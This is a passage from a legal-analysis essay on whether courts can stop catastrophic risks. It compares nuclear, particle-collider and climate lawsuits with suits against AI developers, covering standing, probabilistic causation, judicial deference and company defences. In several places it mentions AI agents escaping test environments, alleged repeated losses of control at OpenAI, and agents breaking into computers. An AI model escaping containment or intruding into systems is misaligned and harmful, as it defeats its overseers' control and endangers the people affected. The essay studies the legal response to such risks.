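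There is also a practical argument for limiting who may sue. If everyone in the country could sue to stop an AI model, a company that defeated one claimant could face the same case from another the next day, because a judgment does not normally bind people who took no part in the case. The company would have to win every case, since a single loss could stop the model. Letting everyone sue would also bring more weak cases. Hunt represented himself and filed a complaint that relied heavily on "could" and "may", and future defendants can now cite the ruling against better-prepared claimants.

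The standing requirement also lets the people most directly affected by a wrong decide how to respond. Hugging Face chose not to sue OpenAI, and LASST's lawsuit partly overrides that choice. But a victim may have private reasons for not suing. Nvidia, which agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, sells AI chips and has little to gain from a fight with a major developer. Hugging Face's decision not to sue is therefore poor evidence that the public faces no danger.

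These arguments weaken when the possible harm is irreversible. Courts can usually wait for a better claimant, because someone will eventually be injured and bring a stronger case. If the first real injury is a global catastrophe, no later case will correct the mistake of waiting. The argument that voters can replace a government that regulated badly has the same limit, because it assumes that they survive the catastrophe.

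The democratic argument also applies less well to lawsuits against companies. Johnson and the mifepristone doctors wanted judges to supervise the federal government. Hunt sued a private business under state law on product safety and nuisance, which courts have applied for generations. But he still asked one judge to decide whether a whole state could use a major technology, so the concern about judicial power remained.

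One compromise is to require a lower probability when the harm would be greater. Federal courts have occasionally accepted very small risks. In 2006 an appeals court in Washington, D.C., let an environmental group challenge a rule on an ozone-depleting pesticide, although the rule would give any one person only about a 1 in 200,000 lifetime chance of skin cancer. The group had almost half a million members, so two or more of them would probably develop the disease. Other judges have been stricter, but the case shows that a small, shared risk can be enough if the claimant can put a credible number on it. The government's own scientists had modelled the effects of ozone loss, whereas nobody has an equally accepted model of AI catastrophe.

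Irreversibility is a good reason to relax the requirements that an injury be imminent and different from everyone else's, but claimants should still have to show that the danger is real. A state law could do this by letting qualified organisations sue only to enforce specific duties, such as following a published safety plan, and only once the attorney general has had a chance to act. Charities would then not have to pretend that the staff time they spend on the issue is the real injury, and courts would not have to choose among millions of possible claimants.

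## How can causation be proved before the harm occurs?

A claimant with standing must still connect the defendant's conduct to the danger. Lawyers discuss this under the heading of causation, but it involves four separate questions:

- Does the conduct raise the risk at all?
- Is the risk large enough for a court to act on?
- If many people contribute to the risk, how much of it belongs to this defendant?
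- If people have already fallen ill or died, did this source cause it?

A good answer to one of these questions does not help with the others. A Peruvian farmer persuaded German judges that a power company could be responsible for its share of a danger, but he lost because the danger was too small.

### Does testing a missile make war more likely?

In July 1983 Operation Dismantle, a Canadian disarmament group, sued with 26 other peace organisations to stop the United States from testing cruise missiles in Canada, according to Pendergrast's *Canada tests the Charter* (1983). The groups relied on section 7 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects life, liberty and security of the person. They argued that the missile increased the risk of nuclear war and made Canada a more likely target, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Operation Dismantle Case*. They said the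 missile was small and hard to detect, so rival powers could not verify arms-control agreements and would have less warning of an attack.

The government asked the courts to dismiss the case before trial, when judges normally assume that the claimant's facts are true. But in May 1985 Chief Justice Brian Dickson, writing for five of the six judges of Canada's Supreme Court, held that judges need not assume speculation is true. He found the causal link "too uncertain, speculative and hypothetical to sustain a cause of action" (quoted in the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Operation Dismantle v. The Queen*).

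Dickson reasoned that nobody could predict how sovereign states would react to the tests, and that the tests might deter a war as easily as provoke one.

Justice Bertha Wilson thought a trial was the place to find out whether the groups could prove their case. She would still have dismissed it, because almost everything a state does raises or lowers some risk to its citizens' lives. Her view of the procedure is more persuasive than Dickson's, since historians and former officials could have testified about how the Soviet Union had responded to earlier weapons. Following her procedure probably would not have changed the result. According to The Peace Calendar, even the president of Operation Dismantle conceded that the case would not be easy to prove.

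Dickson's objection applies to most lawsuits over nuclear policy, because governments that keep nuclear weapons say the weapons prevent the war their opponents fear. It applies to only some claims about AI. For example, if a company's agents can break out of a test environment, the danger does not depend on how another government or company reacts. But a claim that a new model will push competitors into a reckless race does depend on their reactions, and the company can answer that a careful developer at the front of the race makes everyone safer. A judge would have as much trouble testing that answer as Dickson had with deterrence.

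### How small a risk can a court act on?

In 1946 an American appeals court heard a case about a coal company that was removing the pillars holding up its mine in the Kentucky mountains. A railway company feared this would cause a landslide onto its track. The trial judge had refused an injunction, partly because a slide would kill people only if a train was passing at the time. The appeals court reversed the decision and said that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

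Courts cannot apply that literally, since every mine and railway puts human life at some risk. The case is better authority for a narrower point. Everyone understood how landslides happen, and the trial judge had found that some slipping was probable, so the only unlikely part was that a slip would coincide with a train.

*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) revived this precedent for the dispute over the Large Hadron Collider. CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, was about to start the collider, and a few people feared that its collisions would create microscopic black holes that would grow and swallow the Earth. None of their lawsuits led to a ruling on whether they were right. A Swiss court dismissed one because treaties give CERN immunity. The European Court of Human Rights refused an urgent request to halt the collider, sending a short email that gave no reasons.

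In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy*, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner argued in a Hawaii court that the American government, which had helped pay for the Large Hadron Collider, should have studied its environmental impact first. Judge Helen Gillmor ruled in 2008 that American involvement was too slight to give her jurisdiction. The case finally failed in 2010 because the claimants had not shown a "credible threat of harm", as Zyga reported in *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court* (2010).

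Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave the most developed reasoning. A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, wanted Germany to use its membership to limit the collider to energies that older machines had already reached. She said the limit should stay until experiments had disproved the danger.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010) built on its Kalkar ruling, under which the state must act on a lower probability when the possible harm is greater. The court held that if a scientific project might cause harm on an apocalyptic scale, current science must practically rule the disaster out. If scientists are discussing a comprehensible way it could happen, or cannot entirely exclude one, the state must take precautions. If the state is helping to create the risk, it must stop.

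The court still ruled against the woman, finding her "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about", in the translation used by *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010). Even the few scientists who thought a disaster possible said only that nobody had refuted their models, and most of their colleagues said the models had already been refuted. The judges refused to make the government disprove every warning by experiment, because that would make large-scale basic research almost impossible.

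Under this test, the harm can be improbable, but the claimant must explain well how it could happen. A claimant worried about AI could offer a better explanation than the woman in Zurich did, because many leading researchers describe how a loss of control might happen and developers have reported agents escaping from tests. The claimant would struggle more with the rest of the ruling. Germany was a member of CERN, whereas most frontier AI developers are private companies, and the judges give governments wide discretion over how to regulate them.

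### When the experts say the risk is zero

CERN's physicists said the collider posed no conceivable danger. Johnson, a law professor, asked how a judge who cannot follow the physics should treat that assurance.

The usual methods of proving causation work badly before the harm occurs. To decide whether to admit expert evidence, American judges consider whether a theory is testable, whether other scientists have reviewed it and whether the field accepts it. These criteria are hard to apply to the theory that an experiment could create a black hole that destroys the Earth. The only decisive test is to run the experiment, which would destroy the planet if the theory is correct, and the scientists whose acceptance judges would consider are the ones who want to run it.

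Multiplying the probability of the disaster by its cost does not settle the matter either. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, raising its probability from zero to one in a trillion raises the expected loss from zero to infinity. Results based on finite values are nearly as unstable. Richard Posner, a judge known for applying economics to law, assessed an earlier collider on Long Island. He valued extinction at $600 trillion, using $50,000 per life, put the risk at one in 10 million a year, and found a net loss of $100 million over ten years. Johnson lowered the value of a life to $35,000, raised the guessed research benefits from $250 million to $350 million a year, and got a gain of $1.1 billion.

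A more useful idea comes from Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, three philosophers at Oxford whom Johnson cites. An expert's estimate is reliable only if the argument behind it is sound, so the full risk has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound argument) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed argument) × P(flawed)

Suppose experts put the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that their argument contains a serious error. If it does, the real risk is one in 10,000. The possibility of error then contributes a risk of one in 10 million, a hundred times the experts' own figure.

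Careful scientists do make errors of this kind. In 1954 American weapons designers left one reaction of lithium-7 out of their model, and the Castle Bravo test in the Marshall Islands yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted five. Physicists have also changed their reasons for calling colliders safe. In 1999 they said that no foreseeable collider could make a black hole. After new theories suggested that a collider might, they argued that any black hole would evaporate. By 2008 CERN's safety argument relied partly on the observation that eight dense stars had survived.

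Johnson would therefore have judges examine matters they can understand: how new the theory is, how likely ordinary mistakes in data or calculation are, whether loyalty to the group has made people credulous, and whether those people have careers or money at stake. He thought the answers looked unpromising for CERN, but he took no position on whether a judge should stop the collider.

His questions help a judge decide how far to trust an assurance, but they do not show how likely the disaster is. A mistake in a safety paper, for example, does not mean that black holes are dangerous. In the formula, most of the risk comes from the case where the experts are wrong, and nobody can reliably estimate that risk. Most new science would also fail at least one of the four tests, because the people who understand it usually work in it.

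The tests seem better suited to AI companies, whose safety assurances concern products they want to sell. A judge can compare those assurances with actual failures, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

### A small share of a large danger

Saúl Luciano Lliuya is a farmer and mountain guide in Huaraz, a Peruvian city below the glacial lake Palcacocha. In 2015 he sued the German power company RWE, arguing that its emissions had helped melt the glacier and that the growing lake might burst its banks and flood his house. RWE had produced an estimated 0.47 per cent (later revised to 0.38 per cent) of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions, and he asked it to pay the same share of the cost of flood protection, about €17,000.

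The first court, in Essen, rejected the claim because it could find no "linear causal chain" between particular emissions and particular effects, according to The Climate Litigation Database's *Luciano Lliuya v. RWE AG*. The court also considered RWE's contribution too small, as the Bundestag's *Haftung für globale Emissionen?* notes.

The appeal court in Hamm disagreed on both points. Lliuya argued that carbon dioxide from RWE's power stations warms the atmosphere, the warming melts the glacier, the lake rises, and falling rock or ice sends a wave over the lake's edge. The judges accepted that a chain this long could establish responsibility. Each step followed from the laws of physics, and nobody else's decision intervened. The Canadian peace groups' chain was not comparable because it ran through the decisions of foreign governments.

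To establish causation, it was enough that the danger of a flood would have been noticeably smaller without RWE's emissions, even if they could not have caused one alone. Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* explains that the judges compared RWE's share with those of other emitters, not with the world total. No single company had produced as much as 3.6 per cent, and RWE's contribution was about a tenth of the largest. EAPIL's *The Regional Court of Hamm Rules on Saul Luciano Lliuya v. RWE* (2025) points out that one person's emissions, by contrast, are too small to create liability.

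Lliuya lost in May 2025 because the judges found a flood at his house too unlikely. Two court-appointed experts put the chance of one reaching it within 30 years at about 1 per cent. They thought the water would be at most 20 centimetres deep and would not damage the structure, according to Baker McKenzie's *Germany milestone decision gives a tailwind to climate lawsuits against companies* (2025). His own expert said that thawing permafrost was weakening the rock and put the chance at 10 or even 20 per cent. The judges preferred the court's experts, whose approach Verfassungsblog (2025) criticised as unusually restrictive. The judges added that any chance below 5 per cent would still be too low.

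The judges were applying a rule of property law to shallow water in one house, so it would be a mistake to treat 5 per cent as a general threshold. They did not consider what probability would be enough if a million people might die. The collider ruling, from a higher German court, suggests that a far lower probability would be enough in such a case, although it concerned the state's duties rather than a company's.

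The reasoning about shares is harder to apply to AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect whoever emits it, so a company's percentage of emissions is a fair measure of its contribution to the danger. AI has no comparable unit. A company with a tenth of the industry's computing power could account for almost none of the risk, or for most of it if the company were careless.

California's Supreme Court faced a related difficulty in 1980. A woman whose mother had taken the drug DES during pregnancy had developed a tumour but could not discover which company had made the pills. The court let her claim damages from several manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. That was reasonable because the pills were practically identical and equally dangerous, which is not true of AI models.

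### Cancer after the Nevada tests

Nobody disputed that fallout victims had suffered harm, but they had to show what caused it. Nearly 1,200 people sued the United States over some 500 deaths and injuries that they blamed on open-air bomb tests in Nevada in the 1950s and 1960s, according to Judge Logan in the later appeal. Judge Bruce Jenkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah heard 24 of the claims as samples and decided them in *Allen v. United States* (1984).

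A cancer caused by fallout looks like any other cancer. As Ball explained in *The Problems and Prospects of Fashioning a Remedy for Radiation Injury Plaintiffs* (1985), a claimant may be able to show only that such illnesses have become more common in the area.

Statisticians can convert that increase into a probability for each patient. Imagine a population in which ten people would normally develop leukaemia over some period. After exposure to fallout, 20 do. The relative risk, meaning the rate among exposed people divided by the normal rate, is 2. Ten of the 20 would have fallen ill anyway, so the chance that fallout caused any one patient's illness is 10 in 20, or 50 per cent. The general formula is:

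Probability of causation = (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk

| Relative risk | Illnesses where 10 were expected | Extra illnesses | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 15 | 5 | 33% |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 67% |

A claimant in an ordinary civil case must show that causation is more than 50 per cent likely. If the only evidence is statistical, the exposure must have more than doubled the risk (a relative risk above 2). This calculation assumes that everyone exposed faced the average risk, so evidence of a person's dose or age at exposure can change the result. It also leaves out people who would have developed cancer anyway but did so earlier because of radiation.

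Under this rule, nobody recovers damages at a relative risk of 1.5, even though fallout causes a third of the illnesses. At a relative risk of 3, every patient recovers damages, including the third whose illnesses fallout did not cause.

Jenkins did not require proof that radiation had doubled a claimant's risk. He reasoned that a court could infer causation if the government had negligently exposed an identifiable group to radiation and a member of the group developed a disease that radiation can cause, unless the government offered persuasive evidence against the connection. His results still broadly matched the statistics. Ten of the 24 claimants won, including all those with leukaemia, according to Time's *Atomic test case*. The epidemiologist Joseph Lyon had reported in 1979 that childhood leukaemia more than doubled in the parts of Utah that received the most fallout, though other scientists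 questioned the methods.

LSU Law Center's *Atomic Fallout Cases* records that an appeals court overturned the ruling in 1987 because the government was immune, not because Jenkins was wrong about causation. Stranaham reported that a federal task force had already concluded that the tests raised the whole exposed population's risk and had in all probability caused a small number of illnesses or deaths. The government could therefore be fairly sure that it had harmed some people, even though most victims could not prove that they were among them.

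Victims of a biological attack could have the same problem if the attacker had used a chatbot. Suppose the chatbot's help raised the chance of success from 2 to 3 per cent. The relative risk is 1.5, so the probability that a successful attack depended on that help is only 33 per cent, and the victims would lose under the ordinary rule. Before the attack, a judge would decide whether the extra percentage point of risk justified an order, without having to decide whether the help had caused an attack.

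### A 1 per cent risk and five developers

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that AI will cause a disaster killing a million people in the next ten years, and that five developers each contribute 0.2 percentage points. At $10 million per death, the expected loss is $100 billion (0.01 × 1,000,000 × $10 million), or $20 billion per developer.

If somebody sues one of the five companies, the judge can ban its new models, which would remove its share of the risk and cost the company and its customers $50 billion. Or the judge can order extra safeguards, which would halve its share and cost $5 billion.

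| Rule the judge applies | Ban new models? | Order safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster must be more likely than not | No: 1 per cent is far below 50 | No, for the same reason |
| Expected harm must exceed the cost of preventing it | No: it prevents $20 billion of harm and costs $50 billion | Yes: they prevent $10 billion of harm and cost $5 billion |
| Precaution: the developer must practically rule out disaster | Yes | Not enough, because half the risk remains |

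The more-likely-than-not rule treats a 49 per cent chance of a million deaths as no danger at all. It also produces a perverse result after a disaster. If one of five developers' models caused the disaster but nobody can tell which, each developer has a 20 per cent chance of being responsible, so all five escape liability.

The "more likely than not" rule is hard to apply here partly because it was designed for deciding whether a fact is true. A judge could apply it to the existence of the risk instead, asking whether it is more likely than not that AI poses a 1 per cent danger. That is a sensible use of the rule, but the judge would still have to decide how much danger is too much.

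Weighing expected harm answers that question but, like Weil's formula for punitive damages, it depends heavily on an estimate that experts dispute. If the total risk is 0.1 per cent, the safeguards prevent only $1 billion of harm and are not worth their $5 billion cost. If it is 5 per cent, the developer's share comes to $100 billion and even the ban is justified. A judge can simplify the problem by calculating the total risk above which each measure is worthwhile, which here is 0.5 per cent for the safeguards and 2.5 per cent for the ban. The judge then needs to know only whether the credible estimates fall above or below those figures.

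The precautionary rule avoids the argument over numbers by making the developer prove safety. But it would lead to the same ban if the risk were 100 times smaller, and it doesn't account for the harm the ban might do. The developer's share of the risk amounts to 2,000 expected deaths, so if its new models would have saved 3,000 lives through better medicine, the ban would cause more deaths than it prevented.

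The example also makes all three rules look better than they are, because it assumes that the developers' contributions to the risk are equal and separate. If competitors took over half of the banned company's work at the same level of danger, the ban would reduce the total risk by only 0.1 percentage points. Hunt's suit in Hawaii faced a version of this problem as a question of redressability. If the danger came mainly from the race between companies, stopping any one of them might barely reduce it, although stopping all five would remove it.

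### What do the executives' own estimates prove?

The four nonprofits suing in San Francisco say the companies themselves assign "terrifying and intolerably high odds" to a disaster (Athrappully 2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". Elon Musk, who owns SpaceXSI, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. In the example above, any of these numbers would justify a ban.

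American courts generally allow a plaintiff to use a company's own statements against it, so the judge may well admit this evidence. Its value depends on what the nonprofits are trying to prove with it.

An executive's public statements about a danger are strong evidence that the company knew of it. In the RWE case, the Hamm judges held that a large energy company could have foreseen the effects of its emissions from the mid-1960s, because it should have kept up with the science in its field. A court would not need to make that inference if an executive had described the danger in public. Such statements would also make it hard for a company to dismiss the risk as outsiders' fantasy, as most physicists did with the black-hole theory.

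The two executives' statements are weak evidence of probability. "Really badly" could describe many outcomes short of extinction, and neither executive has published a calculation that an opposing expert could check. Executives may exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful or to influence regulation, and they may play it down to reassure customers. Anthropic's warning to investors that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe has another purpose, since companies disclose risks partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. Judges should look for bias in warnings as well as in scientists' assurances, where Johnson wanted them to look for it.

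The estimates are weakest as evidence of any one company's contribution to the risk. Amodei was talking about AI as a whole, including models built by competitors. Anthropic has long argued that it is better to have safety-minded developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Its chief executive could therefore consistently believe that the overall risk is 25 per cent and that it would be higher without Anthropic. To reject that view, a court would have to determine how the rest of the industry would behave if Anthropic were absent.

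Records of a company's own failures are more useful, but even the 80 or more losses of control that California alleges at OpenAI are weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. If 80 comparable incidents had all ended without one, a statistician could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the chance per incident was below about 4 per cent (roughly 3 ÷ 80). The true figure could be one in 100 or one in a billion. But the incidents would be good evidence that the company's containment does not work, and a judge could order the company to fix its containment without first estimating the odds of extinction.

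## When do judges defer to governments, and what can they order?

A claimant who has standing and good evidence can still lose if the judge decides that the question belongs to the government, if the law protects the defendant from being sued, or if no court could supervise the order the claimant wants. Deference and immunity have defeated most claims against governments over nuclear weapons. Both defences are much weaker for AI companies, so suits against them are more likely to depend on whether a judge can write a workable order.

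### The Marshall Islands in an American court

In *Baker v. Carr* (1962), the Supreme Court listed six signs of a political question, which American judges leave to Congress or the president. Any one sign can be enough. The two that have mattered most in the nuclear cases are that the Constitution gives the decision to another branch of government and that judges have no workable standard for making it.

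The Marshall Islands faced both judicial deference and limits on what courts can order when it sued the United States in a federal court in California. It asked the court to declare that the United States had broken Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and to order the US government to convene disarmament talks within a year. The trial judge dismissed the case in 2015, partly because he could not bind the other countries that would have to negotiate.

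An appeals court upheld the dismissal. Judge McKeown (2017), in *Republic of the Marshall Islands v. United States of America*, gave three grounds:

1. Article VI is not self-executing, so American judges cannot apply it directly. In it, governments promise future action and leave terms such as "effective measures" undefined.
2. Since no judge can enforce the article, no order could redress the islands' injury.
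3. The Constitution leaves negotiations with other countries to the president, and judges have no standard for supervising them.

McKeown acknowledged that all three objections came from the separation of powers, so the islands had in effect met one objection in three forms. They fairly replied to part of it that judges often decide whether employers and unions have bargained in good faith. McKeown answered that a judge would also have to decide which disarmament measures were effective and how soon was early enough. Her answer is persuasive against an order to convene a conference, but less so against a declaration that a government had broken its promise. She held, however, that a declaration also requires a right that courts can enforce.

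The United States accepted that the treaty was legally binding, but it had not consented to the parallel case at the ICJ, so no court could enforce its duty. In 1969, Senator William Fulbright had assured colleagues debating the treaty that nobody would be able to enforce it against the United States.

The same appeals court, the Ninth Circuit (2024), later used the doctrine to dismiss a case about American support for Israel's operations in Gaza. The Palestinian claimants had invoked the duty to prevent genocide.

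### Cruise missiles at Greenham Common

In November 1983 a group of British women and two members of Congress sued in New York to stop the United States from deploying 96 cruise missiles at Greenham Common, an air base west of London. They argued that the missiles made a nuclear war or accident likely. The government replied that foreign policy belonged to the president.

In *Greenham Women Against Cruise Missiles v. Reagan*, Judge Edelstein (1984) accepted that the women were asking whether the missile deployment was lawful, not whether it was wise, and that courts decide what is lawful. He dismissed their case anyway because he saw no manageable way to decide the facts. He would have had to determine whether the missiles made war more or less likely, and much of the evidence was in secret files or held by foreign governments. He also feared that an injunction would divide NATO and weaken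 the American position in arms talks. The Second Circuit affirmed the dismissal in *Greenham Women Against Cruise Missiles v. Reagan* (1985).

Canada's Supreme Court faced the same uncertainty in *Operation Dismantle*, but treated it as a failure to show causation. The judges agreed that they could review a cabinet decision about defence under the Charter. A claimant with better evidence could therefore try again in Canada, whereas Edelstein's reasoning would keep the subject out of court however good the evidence became. His approach also ended the case before the women could present any evidence, even though judges routinely decide disputed facts and rule against claimants who cannot prove them.

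### Trident in the English courts

English courts have no formal list of political questions, but they usually reach similar results on defence. In March 2000 the Environment Agency authorised the disposal of radioactive waste from Aldermaston and Burghfield, where Britain makes and services the warheads for its Trident missiles. Emanuela Marchiori, who lived nearby in Reading, and an anti-nuclear company challenged the permits. The agency had counted the nuclear deterrent as a benefit without asking whether Britain should have one or whether it was legal.

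Mr Justice Turner dismissed the challenge in 2001, according to *trident nuclear missiles and environment law*, an account by CMS, the law firm that represented the sites' operator. He held that it was not the Environment Agency's role to question defence policy, and that the protesters had quoted the ICJ's 1996 opinion selectively. The Court of Appeal agreed in *Marchiori v The Environment Agency* (2002), holding that the defence of the nation was a matter for the Crown. It still considered the argument that the policy violated humanitarian law, but found nothing to support it.

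Marchiori did prove that the agency broke the law in one respect, by amending the draft permits without consulting the agriculture ministry again. The judge, Turner, refused to cancel the permits because the amendments were minor and cancellation would have returned the sites to the defence ministry's control, which was less open. English judges have discretion over remedies in such cases, so a claimant can prove that the government broke the law and still be refused a remedy.

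Judges may defer to a government even when it accepts that a risk exists. In 2024 Britain suspended some arms exports because of a clear risk that Israel would use the equipment in serious violations of the law of armed conflict, but it exempted parts for the F-35 fighter that entered a shared international supply chain. In *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade*, the judges Males and Steyn (2025) refused permission for a Palestinian human-rights organisation's challenge. They said the challenge faced "a high hurdle" because ministers accountable to Parliament considered the exemption vital to national security.

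### Unlawful bombings and no compensation

In December 1963 the Tokyo District Court (1963) ruled in *Shimoda v. The State* that the United States had broken international law by dropping atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Ryuichi Shimoda and four others had sued Japan for damages, arguing that it owed them compensation because it had given up their claims against the United States in the 1951 peace treaty.

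Japan had protested in August 1945 that the Hiroshima bomb was illegal, but in court it argued that no rule had prohibited atomic bombs at the time. The judges answered that existing principles applied to new weapons. They reasoned that because neither Hiroshima nor Nagasaki was resisting an approaching army, the attacker could lawfully aim only at military targets. An atomic bomb could not hit those targets without also hitting the hundreds of thousands of civilians around them. The judges also found that the bombs had caused unnecessary suffering.

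The claimants lost because the judges could find no court in which they could ever have enforced a claim:

- Under international law, individuals could claim compensation only if a treaty gave them that right.
- Japanese courts could not try the United States, because of state immunity, the rule that one country's courts do not judge another country's official acts.
- American law protected the government and President Truman from liability.

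Japan had therefore given up nothing of legal value and owed nothing in return. The judges thought the survivors deserved much more help, but said the legislature and cabinet had to provide it.

The Tokyo judges reached a firmer conclusion than the ICJ did in 1996 partly because they were judging two attacks that had already happened, while the ICJ had to consider every possible use of nuclear weapons. *Shimoda* therefore offers little guidance on keeping nuclear weapons as a deterrent. State immunity has also not weakened much since *Shimoda*. In 2012 the ICJ held that Italian courts had to grant Germany immunity even for crimes its army committed in the Second World War.

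### When officials had a choice

A 1946 statute lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence. It excludes claims arising from combat, claims arising abroad and claims over "discretionary functions", meaning decisions that involve judgment about policy. The last exception applies even when officials choose badly, and it is why the victims of the Nevada nuclear tests lost on appeal after winning at trial.

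The protection applies only when officials have a choice. In 1988 the Supreme Court considered the case of a baby who had caught polio from a vaccine. The family said the regulator had licensed the vaccine without obtaining test data that the law required. The justices let the claim proceed because officials have no discretion to ignore a mandatory rule.

A similar distinction applies to people who seek an injunction instead of money. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that federal judges can order an agency to take a specific step the law requires, but not to do a better job generally. Someone who sued the United States today for failing to regulate AI would probably lose on that ground. They would have a much better case if Congress had required officials to test each advanced model before release and the officials had skipped a test.

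### Can AI companies borrow these defences?

In *Hunt*, the Hawaii case, OpenAI argued that the judge could not rule without "subjectively balancing competing society-wide policy interests", according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). Two months later it invoked the political question doctrine by name, MLex's *OpenAI defends motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025) reported. Judge Otake dismissed the case for lack of standing, so she did not decide whether the doctrine applied.

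The political question doctrine is poorly suited to protecting a company, because it covers decisions by Congress and the president, and neither had decided how OpenAI should test its models. Judges have applied it to private defendants when a ruling against them would also condemn the government. In 2007 the Ninth Circuit dismissed claims against Caterpillar, whose bulldozers the Israeli army had used to demolish homes, because the United States had paid for the bulldozers. A developer could make a similar argument about a system it built for the Pentagon, but could hardly make it about a chatbot it sells to the public.

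State courts do not have to follow the federal doctrine, and California has a milder one. Its judges may decline to hear a claim under the Unfair Competition Law if granting an order would require them to make complex economic policy. In 2001 an appeals court declined to hear such a claim in a dispute about how a health insurer shared financial risk with medical groups. The five companies facing a freeze in San Francisco could cite that case. It would help OpenAI less against California's suit, which concerns break-ins and misleading statements that existing law covers.

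#### Federal law against state law

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. In 2025 the Senate removed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Hunt argued that this left states free to regulate AI, and OpenAI called the argument meritless. Hunt was right that Congress had not taken that power away, but this did not give him standing or a valid claim.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the department has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an act of Congress. The department has done badly in trying to stop states from suing companies. It lost the Hawaii climate case over standing. Jones Day's *Federal Court Dismisses Government's Attempt to Block Hawaii's Climate Change Lawsuit* reports that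 it also lost a similar case against Michigan and filed another against Minnesota in May 2026. Unless Congress acts, an AI company will probably do better by raising pre-emption itself, as two oil companies have done in Colorado.

#### *Suncor v. Boulder County*

The city and county of Boulder sued Exxon Mobil and Suncor in 2018, seeking damages under Colorado law for the local costs of climate change. The companies argue that federal law rules this out. National Law Review's *Future of Climate Liability Litigation Up in the Air in Suncor* reports that the highest courts of Colorado and Hawaii have let such claims proceed, while Maryland's highest court and a federal appeals court in New York have rejected them.

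The US Supreme Court heard the case on 5 October 2026 and had not ruled by the middle of that month. It may not settle the question. The justices also asked whether they had jurisdiction, since the Colorado case is at an early stage. CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit* notes that Justice Samuel Alito has withdrawn, which makes a 4–4 tie possible. A tie would let Boulder's lawsuit continue but would set no precedent.

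For AI, the reasoning will matter more than who wins. The companies make three arguments, and each would affect AI suits differently:

- The Clean Air Act already governs emissions. A ruling on this ground would barely touch AI, for which Congress has passed no comparable statute.
- One state may not apply its law to pollution that starts in others. This could hurt Florida, which wants to control work that OpenAI does elsewhere.
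- Claims over worldwide emissions interfere with the president's control of foreign affairs. If the justices accept this, AI companies could say the same about any suit based on a global danger, especially one that affects competition with China.

National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder County* reports that the justices at the hearing discussed the difference between the state where pollution originates and the state where it does harm. In 1987 the Court had held that Vermont residents could sue a New York paper mill under New York law but not under Vermont's. By analogy, California is in a stronger position than Florida because OpenAI is based in San Francisco, though the comparison is imperfect because a company can make its decisions in one state and train its models in several others.

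Boulder says its case is about deceptive marketing and local injuries. A state suing an AI company over false safety claims could frame its case the same way, and would then depend less on what the justices say about global harm.

#### Free speech and platform immunity

AI companies also argue that the First Amendment protects their models' answers as speech. In the Character.AI case in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties then settled, so there was no appeal. The issue may return in the lawsuits over the shooting at Florida State University. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported that OpenAI asked a federal court on 25 November 2026 to dismiss the amended claims, arguing that they had no basis in established law.

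Online platforms have a separate immunity under Section 230, a 1996 statute that stops courts from treating them as the publisher of information someone else provided. A chatbot composes its own answers, so its developer has trouble arguing that someone else provided them. Justice Neil Gorsuch made roughly this point in 2023, during a hearing about YouTube's recommendations. In 2024 a federal appeals court went further and held that TikTok's recommendations of other people's videos could count as TikTok's own speech, which the immunity does not cover.

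Neither defence helps much when an AI agent breaks into a computer, because a break-in is not speech, even when software carries it out. The speech defence is stronger against an order not to publish something, such as a model's weights. American courts are extremely reluctant to ban publication in advance, but in March 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. He reasoned that wrongly restricting the press would do less harm than wrongly allowing an article that could contribute to nuclear annihilation. Six months later a newspaper published similar information, and the government dropped the case.

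The judge in *The Progressive* accepted an argument about catastrophic risk that has usually failed when citizens make it. In this case the government requested the injunction, and a statute expressly allowed injunctions against revealing atomic secrets. The order lost its purpose as soon as someone not bound by it released the information.

#### Can a lawful product be a nuisance?

OpenAI argued in *Hunt* that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product. The abstractness of the harm is a good objection against a claimant like Hunt, but the lawfulness of the product is a weaker one. Many lawful things become nuisances because of how or where someone uses them, and the companies that paid for lead-paint removal in California had sold a legal product.

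Under California law, nothing done under a statute's express authority can be a nuisance. Courts read this narrowly, so an activity is not protected just because no law forbids it. No statute expressly authorises the development of superintelligence. If Congress created a licence for advanced models, a company that held one would have a much better defence, which is a risk supporters of licensing should consider.

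Some states allow fewer nuisance claims. In a 2024 opioid case, Ohio's Supreme Court held that the state's product-liability statute had abolished nuisance claims over the sale of products. Even there, a claim about how a company tests unreleased AI models might survive, because the company has not yet sold them.

### What a judge would have to write

Even if the claimants overcome all these defences, an injunction must define the prohibited conduct clearly enough for a judge to punish disobedience. An order to "develop AI safely" would be far too vague.

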